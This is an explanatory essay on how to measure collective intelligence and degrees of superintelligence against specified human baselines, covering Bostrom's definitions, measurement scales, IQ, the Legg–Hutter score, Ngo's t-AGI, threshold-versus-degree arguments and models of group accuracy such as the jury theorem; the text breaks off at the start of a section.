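# Measuring collective intelligence and degrees of superintelligence against a human baseline

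## What is being measured, and against which humans

Collective intelligence is the ability of a system of many interacting minds to solve intellectual problems. Work teams, firms, academic fields and whole countries all have it to some extent. Superintelligence is a newer idea, usually discussed in connection with machines. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word for an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general domains. The two ideas overlap because large groups of people already solve problems that none of their members could solve alone. This raises the questions of whether such groups are fully or partly superintelligent, and how anyone could tell.

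Three questions follow. The first is whether superintelligence begins at a particular level, where something important changes, or is a matter of degree, like height. The second is how to measure the problem-solving of groups and institutions well enough to compare them with individuals and machines. The third is historical. Bostrom suggests that speech, writing and printing may have given humanity boosts of a comparable size, and anyone who proposes a measure should be able to classify them on the same terms.

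### Speed, numbers and quality

The words "very general domains" exclude anything that outperforms people only in a narrow field. Bats interpret sonar better than people do and calculators are better at arithmetic, but neither is a superintelligence. Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence.

Bostrom's speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. His simplest example is an emulation, a working software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times normal speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind, and its thinking is vastly better in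 quality. Bostrom illustrates this with the gap between people and chimpanzees or elephants, which he thinks is not fully explained by the animals being slower or poorly organised.

*Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, compares the three forms of superintelligence to ways of getting better at baking. Speed superintelligence is like a baker who finishes a cake in a second. Collective superintelligence is like an enormous bakery where each cake still takes an hour but thousands are baked at once. Quality superintelligence is like a baker whose cake the others could not make however long they tried. The guide expresses doubt that the collective form is a separate way of being better, since a group seems more like a means of working faster or reaching better answers.

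The three forms of superintelligence perform differently even on ordinary tasks. A person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but the guide points out that ten people searching in parallel finish only a bit sooner than one. Bostrom generalises that speed helps most with long chains of steps that have to be done in order, while having more people helps most with problems that split into parts they can solve and check separately. He concludes that the three forms may have no definite ranking by what they can do directly. If one system does better on long chains and another on problems that split, nobody can say which is more intelligent without first choosing the tasks.

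### Intelligence, wisdom and welfare

Bostrom defines collective intelligence as only the capacity to solve intellectual problems. He treats it as separate from welfare and from wisdom, which he describes as the ability to get the important things approximately right. This is his answer to the many readers who will object that modern society, for all its numbers and technology, does not look very intelligent. He imagines an organisation with a vast, well-coordinated staff that can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology. It neglects precautions against a catastrophe that could destroy it, grows explosively for a short while and collapses. By his definition, it could still have been a collective superintelligence.

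In an earlier short essay, also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) listed wisdom among the capacities that "intelligence" covers. The narrower definition in the 2014 book is easier to work with, because a researcher can score a group on the problems in front of it without first settling what the group ought to care about. But it does not fully separate intelligence from wisdom. Bostrom's list of strategically important skills includes forecasting and prioritising, and a group that prioritises well is already partway to getting the important things right.

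### Two reference lines

Bostrom graphs a machine's capability over time and adds two horizontal lines for comparison. The lower line, the human baseline, represents the capability of a typical adult with the information sources and technological aids available in developed countries. The upper line, the civilization baseline, represents the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. He fixes both at their 2014 levels, even if people later become more capable. He calls a level vastly above the upper line "strong superintelligence".

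Bostrom's definitions and these lines use different humans as the standard of comparison. Superintelligence in general means outperforming the best human minds. The human baseline is a representative adult, so a machine could pass it and still be much less capable than a good physicist. Collective superintelligence means outperforming every current system, including organisations. A large research institute may outperform any living individual on a wide range of problems and still fail that test, since it is itself one of the systems to beat. Bostrom says that even a 50% increase in the world's population would not be enough to produce a collective superintelligence.

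The range between one adult and all of humanity is also wide. It includes surgical teams, car makers and the world's chemists, and Bostrom's graph has no line for any of them. Placing a machine or an institution in that range requires further baselines, each for a specified group.

### The five parts of a baseline

A usable baseline states who the people are, how many of them there are, what tools they have, how long they work and at what date. Leave one out and the comparison can come out almost any way one likes. Suppose that a machine proves a new theorem in number theory in one day. (The figures in this example are invented.)

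The machine's measured advantage depends on which humans it is compared with. Most adults would never prove the theorem, but they would never prove the theorems an ordinary professional publishes either, so beating them shows little. A specialist in the right branch of number theory might need a hundred days, which would make the machine a hundred times faster than she is.

Ten such specialists could also work on the problem together. If the proof breaks into ten equally hard lemmas that they can prove separately, the group needs ten days and the machine's lead drops to a factor of ten. If the proof depends on one idea, the group must wait until a member has it, and the lead may shrink much less.

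Tools can matter as much as talent. Without a library or a computer, the specialist might need a thousand days instead of a hundred. With a copy of the machine on her desk, she finishes in a day, and the machine no longer has a lead over her. Anyone who sets a baseline now therefore has to decide whether the humans may use AI. Bostrom's representative adult has the technological aids of 2014, but an adult's aids in 2026 may include an AI system, in which case part of the human score comes from the kind of system being tested.

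The time allowed can change the kind of result a test gives. If the specialist may work until she finishes, the result is a ratio of a hundred to one. With a one-week limit, she fails and the machine succeeds, so the result shows only that the machine did better, not by how much.

The date matters because people can learn answers that others have already found. A year after publication, the specialist can look the proof up, and a good student may be able to reproduce it in an evening. Students now routinely prove that no fraction squared equals two, which somebody once had to discover. Without a date, a comparison doesn't separate what people can work out themselves from what they have learned from others. Bostrom's lines need dates for the same reason. A line fixed at 2014 lets one compare machines from different years, but it gradually stops describing living people, so comparing a machine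 with people of its own time requires a second, later line.

### What "twice as intelligent" would require

Once the human comparison group is chosen, what we can say about how far a system exceeds it depends on the kind of scale used. The standard classification of scales goes back to the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, who coined its terms in the early 1940s, and three of his types matter here.

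| Scale | Example | Rescaling that changes nothing of substance | What one may then say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Answers from "strongly agree" to "neutral" | Any change that keeps the order | A is above B |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | *x* becomes *ax* + *b*, with *a* above zero | A exceeds B by as much as C exceeds D |
| Ratio | Length in centimetres | *x* becomes *ax*, with *a* above zero | A is twice B |

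The examples come from *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal Nor Interval* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021), which points out that nobody knows whether the distance from "strongly agree" to "agree" equals the distance from "agree" to "neutral". Celsius degrees are equally spaced, but ratios between Celsius temperatures are not meaningful. The ratio of 20°C to 10°C is 2, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, the warmer one is about 3.5% higher. Only the Kelvin ratio describes the temperatures themselves, because the other two depend on an arbitrary choice of zero.

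To call one mind twice as intelligent as another, one needs a level that counts as no intelligence and a unit that stays the same size all the way up the scale. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, criticise how statisticians and software designers use Stevens's scale types to decide which analyses to run, but these requirements do not depend on that use.

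The idea of a ratio goes back at least to Euclid. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains, in Euclid one magnitude measures another when a whole number of copies of the first make up the second. For example, three one-metre rods laid end to end make up three metres. It is hard to identify a comparable unit of intelligence, and Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence scale with Théodore Simon, recognised this difficulty. *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (Michell, 2012) quotes a remark in which Binet denied that his scale measured intelligence. He wrote that intellectual qualities "are not superposable" and that he had produced a classification, "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". Lewis Terman, who adapted the test for American use, underlined that last phrase in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside it.

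Michell's answer to Terman is that some things can be ranked but don't come in amounts. Prisons can be ranked by security, but one may be more secure than the next because it has a wall, and another because it has a better guard rota. These advantages differ in kind, so they have no common unit. If intelligence is like that, better tests will never show how many times as intelligent one mind is as another. Michell believes that all known psychological attributes are either like this or mere classifications, which most psychometricians would dispute. But his argument has force for quality superintelligence even if one rejects that general claim. Bostrom explains quality superintelligence by pointing to abilities, such as using complex language, that people have and other animals barely have or lack entirely. The difference between a person and a chimpanzee seems to consist of such abilities,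 not of some multiple of the chimpanzee's intelligence.

However, something that can only be ranked at first may later be measured in amounts. Mineralogists used to rank hardness only by seeing which stone scratched which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* list later methods that put hardness on a ratio scale. Whether the same will happen with intelligence is an open question.

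### Why IQ does not help

IQ, the measure most people think of first, ranks a person within a population. The publishers of a test such as the WISC-V, which is widely used for children, first give it to thousands of them. They can then compare each later test-taker with others of the same age, as OpenStax's *Measures of Intelligence* describes, and they repeat the process periodically to recalibrate the test. By convention, the average score is 100 and each standard deviation, a unit of spread around the average, is 15 points. A score of 130 is therefore two standard deviations above the average for one's age.

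The choice of 100 as the average IQ is arbitrary. Riot IQ, a company that sells an intelligence test, warns its customers against saying that a person with an IQ of 125 is 25% smarter than one with 100. If the average were set at zero, the same two people would score 25 and 0, and no such percentage could be calculated. The meaning of differences between scores is also disputed. Riot IQ follows the psychologist Arthur Jensen in treating IQ as an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in intelligence. According to a more cautious passage quoted in *IQ classification*, the step from 100 to 110 may not equal the step from 150 to 160, which would make IQ only an ordinal scale. A version of Stevens's table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists standard scores, the family to which IQ belongs, under "interval" with a question mark, and that uncertainty seems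 justified.

IQ ranks people against each other, so it cannot rank anything well above human level. On a normal curve, the top person among eight billion would have an IQ of about 195, and a higher score would correspond to a rank that nobody holds. Bostrom also objects that even if someone could extend the scale and a future AI scored 6,455, nobody would know what it could do. It might solve test questions with special-purpose tricks and have less general intelligence than an ordinary adult. An IQ of 130 is informative because researchers have observed how people with such scores do at school and at work, but there is no such record for 6,455. He therefore prefers to ask which important tasks a system can carry out, such as technology research and strategic planning.

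Tasks also allow ratio comparisons, because hours, numbers of people and numbers of problems solved all have a true zero. We can say that a machine does in one day what a specialist with the tools of 2014 does in a hundred, without assuming anything about amounts of intelligence. But such a ratio holds only for the task in question, and averaging ratios across tasks can give contradictory results. If system A is twice as fast as system B on one task and half as fast on another, A's average speed relative to B is (2 + 0.5)/2, or 1.25, so A looks 25% faster. B's average speed relative to A is also 1.25, so B looks 25% faster too. A geometric mean, which multiplies the two ratios and takes the square root, removes the contradiction by giving 1 in both directions. Somebody still has to decide which tasks to include and how much each one counts.

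## Conceptual arguments: a threshold or a matter of degree

One way to settle which tasks to include is to include all of them and weight each by a general rule. In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) build such a measure by taking an informal definition of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressing each part mathematically. Their score is the purest form of the degree view, the opposite of the threshold view that superintelligence begins at a particular level.

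### A score over every computable task

In Legg and Hutter's set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action. Guessing coin tosses for money fits this pattern, and so do chess and school exams. An agent π then has the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, and the sum Σ runs over every environment whose behaviour, including any randomness, a computer program could describe. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) therefore halves with every extra bit.

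Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward is at most 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1. They do this to avoid choosing how much weight to give early rewards relative to later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 per cycle, and then earns 1 per cycle from then on. After 100 cycles the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. When the total is capped, rewards must eventually shrink, and each environment determines how much early rewards count relative to later ones.

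The weights have to differ because nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and predicts 10 is using Occam's razor, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and predicts 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motive for defining intelligence this way.

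A toy example with three environments and invented numbers shows how strongly the weights affect the score. If the environments have complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A generalist that earns 0.8, 0.5 and 0 in them scores about 0.116. A specialist that earns 0 in the two simpler environments and a perfect 1 in the most complex one scores about 0.001. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. They rank it below a simple program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

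The score is continuous because it is a weighted sum of quantities that can each change by any small amount. An agent that improves slightly in one environment scores slightly higher. Agents that act at random score near the bottom, and AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward, scores highest. The formula gives human level no special status. But because AIXI's score is the maximum, if people already scored more than half as much as AIXI, no possible system could be twice as intelligent as people by this measure.

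Nobody knows what people would score, because nobody can calculate K. Doing so would require ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those programs will never finish. Researchers can approximate K, but its value also depends on the reference machine, which is roughly the programming language. Legg and Hutter point out that switching machines adds at most a constant number of bits, and they expect the constant to be small for reasonable machines. But even ten bits would change a weight by a factor of about a thousand, which could reverse the ranking of two agents.

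### Groups of people as marks on the scale

A practical measure needs comparisons that people can carry out. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, compares machines with human experts who have limited time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks, but Ngo prefers to treat it as a spectrum. He defines a *t*-AGI as a system that outperforms most experts at most kinds of intellectual work when each expert gets time *t* per task. A one-second AGI beats them at recognising objects or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI beats them at exams and short articles, a one-month AGI at making new scientific discoveries, and a one-year AGI at basically everything. When he wrote, Ngo thought that existing systems were one-second AGIs and close to one-minute AGIs.

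To go beyond single experts, Ngo adds the size of the group. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would beat all of humanity working for a year. The time limit applies to the people but not to the machine. Ngo also sets aside how much computing power the machine uses, since he expects the hard part to be doing a task at all.

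The pair (*t*, *n*) gives only a partial ranking. If one system beats a thousand people working for an hour but loses to a single expert working for a year, and another does the reverse, neither ranks above the other. Although hours and people both have a true zero, a system that can beat twice as many people is not necessarily twice as intelligent, because how much a group gains by doubling in size depends on the task.

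The time limit also doesn't count preparation. In the discussion of Ngo's post, a commenter pointed out that the physicist Ed Witten could answer many questions about string theory in one second, using intuitions that took him years to build. Ngo answered that it isn't fair to pick questions that match what one expert has studied, and that a month of new research should count as a one-month task. The commenter also expected one-month tasks to differ greatly in difficulty for AI. In the commenter's view, AI might soon be able to summarise a 10,000-page book, but a month of original work on a new kind of laser sensor would need new algorithms. Ngo accepted that AI would not become able to do all such tasks at once, but he thought the gaps would be shorter than people might otherwise expect. If he is wrong, *t* is not very useful as a single number.

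### Percentiles, and the gap above the best human

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rank systems against individuals instead. Level 0 is for systems without AI. The levels above it are Emerging (about as good as an unskilled person), Competent (the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (the 90th), Virtuoso (the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). Morris and colleagues grade breadth separately, as narrow or general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces their table, which lists the chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow. Artificial superintelligence is the general version of the top level, and the table lists no system that has achieved it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing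 AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace the choice between narrow and general with finer levels of breadth, one of which requires success across the majority of human cognitive domains.

The levels are unevenly spaced. If skill follows a normal curve, the 90th percentile is about 1.3 standard deviations above the 50th, and the 99th is about one more above the 90th. The best of a million skilled adults would be a further 2.4 standard deviations up. Like IQ, the scale has a ceiling at the best person, so Level 5 includes both a system that narrowly beats the top expert in every field and one that beats all of humanity working together.

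In 2026, Morris and a partly different group of co-authors published a successor, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. A jagged system is far above people at some tasks and below them at others, so no single level describes it well.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures how far a system is above the best human in units of the gap between the best and the median human. But the size of this unit depends on the scale. Suppose, with invented figures, that the median professional needs 100 hours for a task and the best needs 10. If the gap is a difference, it is 90 hours, and a system one gap above the best would have to finish in minus 80 hours, which is impossible. If the gap is a ratio, the best is ten times as fast as the median, so a system one gap above the best needs one hour and a system two gaps above needs six minutes. A ratio is clearly the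 sensible choice for speed, but there is no agreed scale on which to make that choice for the quality of a legal opinion or a scientific idea.

### Outperforming a research field

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, treat intelligence as a continuum and define artificial superintelligence (ASI) by comparison with a human group. Legg and Hutter are among them, and they use the Legg–Hutter score as a guide, not literally. Because the score is continuous, they think AGI and ASI need no exact boundaries, only a large distance between them. By AGI they mean roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. By ASI they mean a system that, on virtually all tasks, reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The system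 must also take less time than the experts, perhaps a tenth or less.

The group in this definition is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. This standard is high enough that nobody has to decide whether a machine made of millions of copies is an individual or a collective. The date prevents the group from winning by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. A footnote takes the group's performance to be the best that well-coordinated people could achieve, whether through one brilliant member or a team of the ideal size. A larger group can therefore never do worse than a smaller one, although this sometimes happens in practice. However, nobody can observe such an idealised group, so any test against it involves some guesswork about how well the experts would have done.

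Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition by "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI when it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. They note that this could set a much higher bar, because people who amplify their abilities with AI might keep contributing far into the range of superintelligence. The definition could also wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed. Even if people had no cognitive work left to add, they would still have to use the system to produce things that people find useful and worthwhile. For these reasons, Genewein and colleagues keep the definition based on the research field.

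Their bar, Ngo's setting for superintelligence and Bostrom's civilization baseline all refer to a group of people, so one can place all three on a single grid of time and group size. "Tens of thousands" is vague, so the table uses 30,000. For Bostrom's baseline, the table uses the 2014 world population of about 7.3 billion and an assumed time limit of one year, since he sets none.

| Definition | People (*n*) | Time (*t*) | Tools | Person-years | Time allowed to the machine |
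|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | 30,000 experts | 10 years | 2010 | 300,000 | About 1 year |
| Superintelligence, Ngo | 8 billion people | 1 year | Not stated | 8 billion | No limit |
| Civilization baseline, Bostrom | 7.3 billion people | 1 year (assumed) | 2014 | 7.3 billion | Not stated |

Bostrom's baseline is nearly the same as Ngo's setting, although Bostrom reserves "strong superintelligence" for systems vastly above that baseline. Genewein and colleagues set a bar that involves about 1/27,000 as much human work as Ngo's, so a system could pass it and still be far below humanity as a whole.

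The size of the gap depends on how many people can contribute. Most of the eight billion could contribute little to a hard problem in number theory. If only one person in a thousand can help, Ngo's group has eight million useful members, and the factor falls from 27,000 to 27. Ngo's bar is also not higher in every respect, because his eight billion people have only one year. The 30,000 experts could get further on a problem whose steps must be done in sequence over a decade, so a system might beat humanity over one year and still lose to a research field over ten. The missing date also matters. If humanity may use the AI systems of the day, the bar rises whenever those systems improve.

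### A threshold that moves

All these definitions measure superintelligence against people at some date. Katja Grace, who ran the online reading group on Bostrom's book, saw this as a problem for the threshold view. Bostrom defines collective superintelligence relative to performance in the early twenty-first century, and he allows that humanity today might count as approaching superintelligence by Pleistocene standards. Grace objected that a concept can hardly play an interesting role in an argument if it refers to different levels of intelligence for different kinds of entity and those levels change over time. She argued that if something special happens when an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, we should expect something similar when an organisation reaches it.

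Another member of the group replied that Bostrom cares about superiority over contemporaries. Suppose people in 2100 build an AI that would have outclassed the humanity of 2014 but seems stupid next to the humanity of 2100. Bostrom would not be particularly interested in it. Walmart and South Korea are more general and more powerful than any living person, but neither is likely to become invincibly superior to its rivals. (Whether firms and states already count as superintelligent is a separate question, which needs their records.)

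This reply explains why the threshold might move, but it makes the threshold a system's lead over everyone else alive at the time, not a level of intelligence. A lead is also a matter of degree, and it depends as much on the runner-up as on the leader. If two equally capable systems appear in the same week, neither has a lead over the other, however far both are above people.

Grace also noted that the usual arguments for explosive self-improvement do not depend on the improver being software, so anyone who expects it of AI but not of organisations needs to explain the difference. She thought this would not be very hard. Genewein and colleagues list some relevant differences. An AI is code that runs on any powerful enough computer, so people can copy it exactly with its memories, speed it up, and pass on what one copy learns to the others. No firm can do this with its staff. But these advantages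 grow with computing power, so they do not establish a particular level either.

### Jumps that disappear on another scale

A sudden change would be the most natural evidence for a threshold, but whether a change looks sudden can depend on the scale. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, illustrates this with chess ratings in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds of one beating the other. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo, so their strength on the more basic measure has grown exponentially. By the standard formula, increasing a lead from 400 to 800 Elo points raises the stronger player's odds of winning from 10:1 to 100:1, but raises their expected score only from 91% to 99%.

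A measure can jump to infinity while the ability it measures barely changes. Suppose a system fails on one task in ten, then on one in a hundred, then on one in a thousand, and finally on none. The average number of tasks between failures goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000 to infinity, but the last step raises the success rate only from 99.9% to 100%. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a physics term for a breakdown in how something is measured rather than in the thing itself. Ngo's *t* might behave similarly. If a one-year AGI already beats people at basically everything, going from one year to unlimited time could add little ability.

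Steady progress can also look like a jump. If a system must get all twenty steps of a task right, raising its reliability on each step from 90% to 99% raises its success rate on the whole task from 12% to 82%. A steep stretch of a graph is therefore poor evidence for a threshold. Better evidence would be an event that is all-or-nothing on every reasonable scale.

### Where a real threshold might lie

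Bostrom's own candidate for a threshold is the crossover, the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than people's. Changing the scale does not move the crossover. If the system accounts for half of the progress at some moment in Elo, it also accounts for half in odds, because rescaling multiplies both contributions at that moment by the same factor. But the rate of progress need not jump at the crossover. If people contribute 10 units of progress a year and the system's contribution rises gradually from zero, total progress is 19.9 units a year when the system contributes 9.9, just before the crossover, and 20.1 when it contributes 10.1, just after.

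The level of intelligence at which the crossover happens also depends on how many people are working on the system. With twice as many, the crossover would come later, when the system was more capable. Credit can be divided only if the contributions are additive. If people choose the experiments, the system runs them, and neither would make progress alone, there may be no fact about who contributed more than half.

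Growth after the crossover may matter more than the crossover itself. Ord models self-improvement as a loop in which each system helps to build a better successor, and he calls the time for one round the generation time. Capability can grow to infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Rounds of half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on would fit infinitely many improvements into one year. If every round takes at least a day, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvement per round. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as machines take over the research, settle at a faster exponential rate, and then level off, in which case the crossover would not be visible in the growth curve.

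Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, focuses on the rate of improvement. He defines a self-improvement coefficient as the growth in capability per unit of resources that the system itself decides to use. He offers a proof that, under certain conditions, a system that improves fast enough eventually becomes superintelligent. Real systems might not keep meeting those conditions. Ord lists several limits that could stop their improvement early, including those of training data, neural networks and silicon chips.

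The best argument for treating the crossover as a threshold is that it could happen quickly. If a system went from slightly better than the best human to far better than all of humanity in a week, people would experience it as a single step, even though the system had passed through every level in between. Genewein and colleagues doubt that there would be a single step. They think AI may instead bring a series of transformative changes, with breakthroughs in one field after another.

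A different kind of threshold would be the ability to solve problems that no number of ordinary people could solve. Suppose a problem depends on one idea, and each person has a one-in-a-million chance of thinking of it within a year. A thousand people together would have about a 0.1% chance, a million would have a 63% chance, and ten million would be almost certain to succeed. If the chance per person is exactly zero, no number of people is enough. A zero chance differs in kind from a tiny one, but the difference is hard to detect. If each person had a one-in-a-quadrillion chance, all eight billion people together would have less than one chance in 100,000.

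The time limit also matters. Legg and Hutter remark that someone with a very long time can deal with a difficult problem without much intelligence, by trying a vast number of solutions. People with unlimited time and paper could even work through a machine's program by hand. But if the program had a quadrillion steps, each depending on the last, it would take them about 32 million years at one step per second, and extra people would not help. So a system could pass this threshold through speed alone, by solving problems in a year that no number of people could solve in that time, even if its thinking were no better than theirs.

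It does have the advantage of giving a yes-or-no answer for any given problem and time limit. Stockfish has probably crossed the threshold at chess, since no team of club players, however large, could beat it. A generally superintelligent system would have to cross the threshold on most tasks, and would presumably do so a few tasks at a time, so the share of tasks on which it has crossed is a matter of degree.

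The point where people add virtually nothing is also a candidate, although Genewein and colleagues decided against using it as their definition. Of all the candidates, we would learn the most from it about the position of people. One could test for it by running a system on a set of tasks, first alone and then with a human team. But if the team improves the results by 20% one year and by 5%, 1% and 0.1% in later years, somebody has to decide which improvement is small enough to count as "virtually" nothing. The team's contribution might vanish in mathematics and remain large wherever the task is to find out what people want. It might even be negative if the team overrules the system when the system is right.

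These events could also come years apart. A system might do most of the work of improving itself but still do nearly everything else better with help from human teams. The threshold view, at least in its simple form, requires the events to happen at about the same level, and there is no obvious reason they should.

### More than one dimension

The threshold view and the degree view both assume that one can have more or less intelligence. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) dispute this. They describe intelligence as "high-dimensional and relational", not as a single quantity that must be above or below human scale. They also find it unclear what "human scale" means, because human intelligence is already collective. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system without understanding what it did for the economy.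 In their view, the system was functionally more intelligent than he was. They see something similar in some reasoning models, which start to simulate debates between different points of view even though developers reward them only for accuracy.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the related argument that human performance is not a natural reference point for machines, because human intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities that evolved under particular pressures. It proposes instead measuring how quickly and efficiently a system learns important new tasks. But somebody still has to decide which tasks are important, and learning speeds will differ from task to task, just as the scores did.

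People who average over tasks can accept that intelligence has many dimensions. The Legg–Hutter score has infinitely many, one for each environment. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds this set of environments too broad could limit it to tasks of current and future human interest, and they agree that real systems' abilities may be uneven across tasks. Chojecki combines ten axes, including planning, memory and economic throughput, in a weighted geometric mean, so high values on some axes cannot easily make up for a very low value on another.

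Any average still needs weights, and the weights can determine which system scores higher. Suppose that system A scores 9 and 2 on two tasks, while system B scores 4 and 5. With equal weights, A leads 5.5 to 4.5. If the second task counts three times as much as the first, B leads 4.75 to 3.75.

The best reply to Evans and colleagues therefore doesn't depend on weights. If A scored 9 and 6, it would beat B under any weighting of the tasks. This is the advantage of requiring superiority on virtually all tasks, as Genewein and colleagues do. Having many dimensions makes it hard to rank a jagged system against people, but a system that is better at everything can still be ranked above them. However, the requirement doesn't determine how much better the system is. A would be 2.25 times as good as B on one task and 1.2 times as good on the other, and different weights could give any figure in between.

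A person without language, schooling or books would be a strange baseline, and even a number theorist working alone relies on proofs by thousands of other people. This is a reason to describe the baseline fully, as Genewein and colleagues do by giving their experts the technology and "cultural artifacts" of 2010. Such a description doesn't show how much of the number theorist's performance is her own, so comparing a machine with her means comparing it with her and her library together.

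Evans and colleagues also expect billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents to work together in shifting combinations. If that happens, there may soon be no purely human research field left to compare a machine with. The baseline would then have to be a past research field, and somebody would have to estimate what its members could have done.

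## Mathematical models of what a group adds to its members

Estimating what a past research field could have done requires a rule for predicting its performance from its members' abilities. The rule depends on whether the members vote, average their estimates, search separately and keep the best result, or divide a job among themselves. Adding members helps enormously in some of these cases and hardly at all in others.

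### Voting

The oldest rule is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. He considered a group that chooses between two options, one of them correct, by majority vote. Each member is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. If the number of members *n* is odd, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

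Here *k* is the number of members who are right, the sum runs from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of *n*. With three members who are each right 60% of the time, there is a 21.6% chance that all three are right and a 43.2% chance that exactly two are, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. A jury of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and a jury of 101 about 98%. If the members are right only 40% of the time, adding members makes the majority less accurate, and a jury of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

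One could use this model to express a machine's ability as a number of people. A machine that answers 98% of yes-or-no questions correctly would match 101 people who are each right 60% of the time. But if each person is right only 51% of the time, it takes about 10,500 people to match the machine. Because a modest change in the members' ability changes the number needed a hundredfold, "as good as *n* people" means little unless we also specify how good the people are.

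The theorem compares the group with a typical member, not with its best one. If one juror is right 99% of the time, she does better alone than the 101 others do together. A group that knows each member's accuracy can do better by weighting the votes. If members vote independently, the best weight for each vote is the logarithm of the odds that the member is right. This gives the 99% juror about eleven times the weight of an ordinary juror. But the group needs a track record to estimate each member's accuracy, and the correct option has to be on the ballot.

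### Averaging

For questions with a numerical answer, a group can average its members' estimates. An identity then connects the group's error with theirs:

(crowd's error)² = average of (individual errors)² − average of (distances from the crowd's estimate)²

Suppose the true value is 100 and four people guess 70, 90, 120 and 140. Their squared errors are 900, 100, 400 and 1,600, which average 750. The crowd's estimate is the mean guess, 105, and the squared distances of the guesses from it average 725. The crowd's squared error is therefore 750 − 725 = 25, so its estimate is off by 5, while the best individual guess is off by 10.

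The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any set of guesses, whether or not they are independent. It guarantees that the crowd's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error, but not that the crowd beats its best member. If the four people guess 110, 120, 130 and 140 instead, their squared errors still average 750, but the spread is only 125. The crowd's estimate of 125 is off by 25, while the person who guessed 110 is off by only 10.

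In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) argues that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles in a group's accuracy. If every member is exactly right, the crowd must be right too, but no amount of spread guarantees a good estimate. In the first group, replacing the guess of 140 with 220 increases the spread from 725 to 3,325, but it also increases the average squared individual error from 750 to 3,950, so the crowd's estimate is off by 25 instead of 5. Variety helps when the errors fall on opposite sides of the truth, and a group usually can't check that in advance.

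If people's errors are independent and unbiased, the typical error of their average estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of people. The average of a hundred people's estimates is then ten times as accurate as one person's estimate, and the average of ten thousand is a hundred times as accurate. Under these assumptions, a large enough crowd could estimate anything to any precision.

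### Errors that members share

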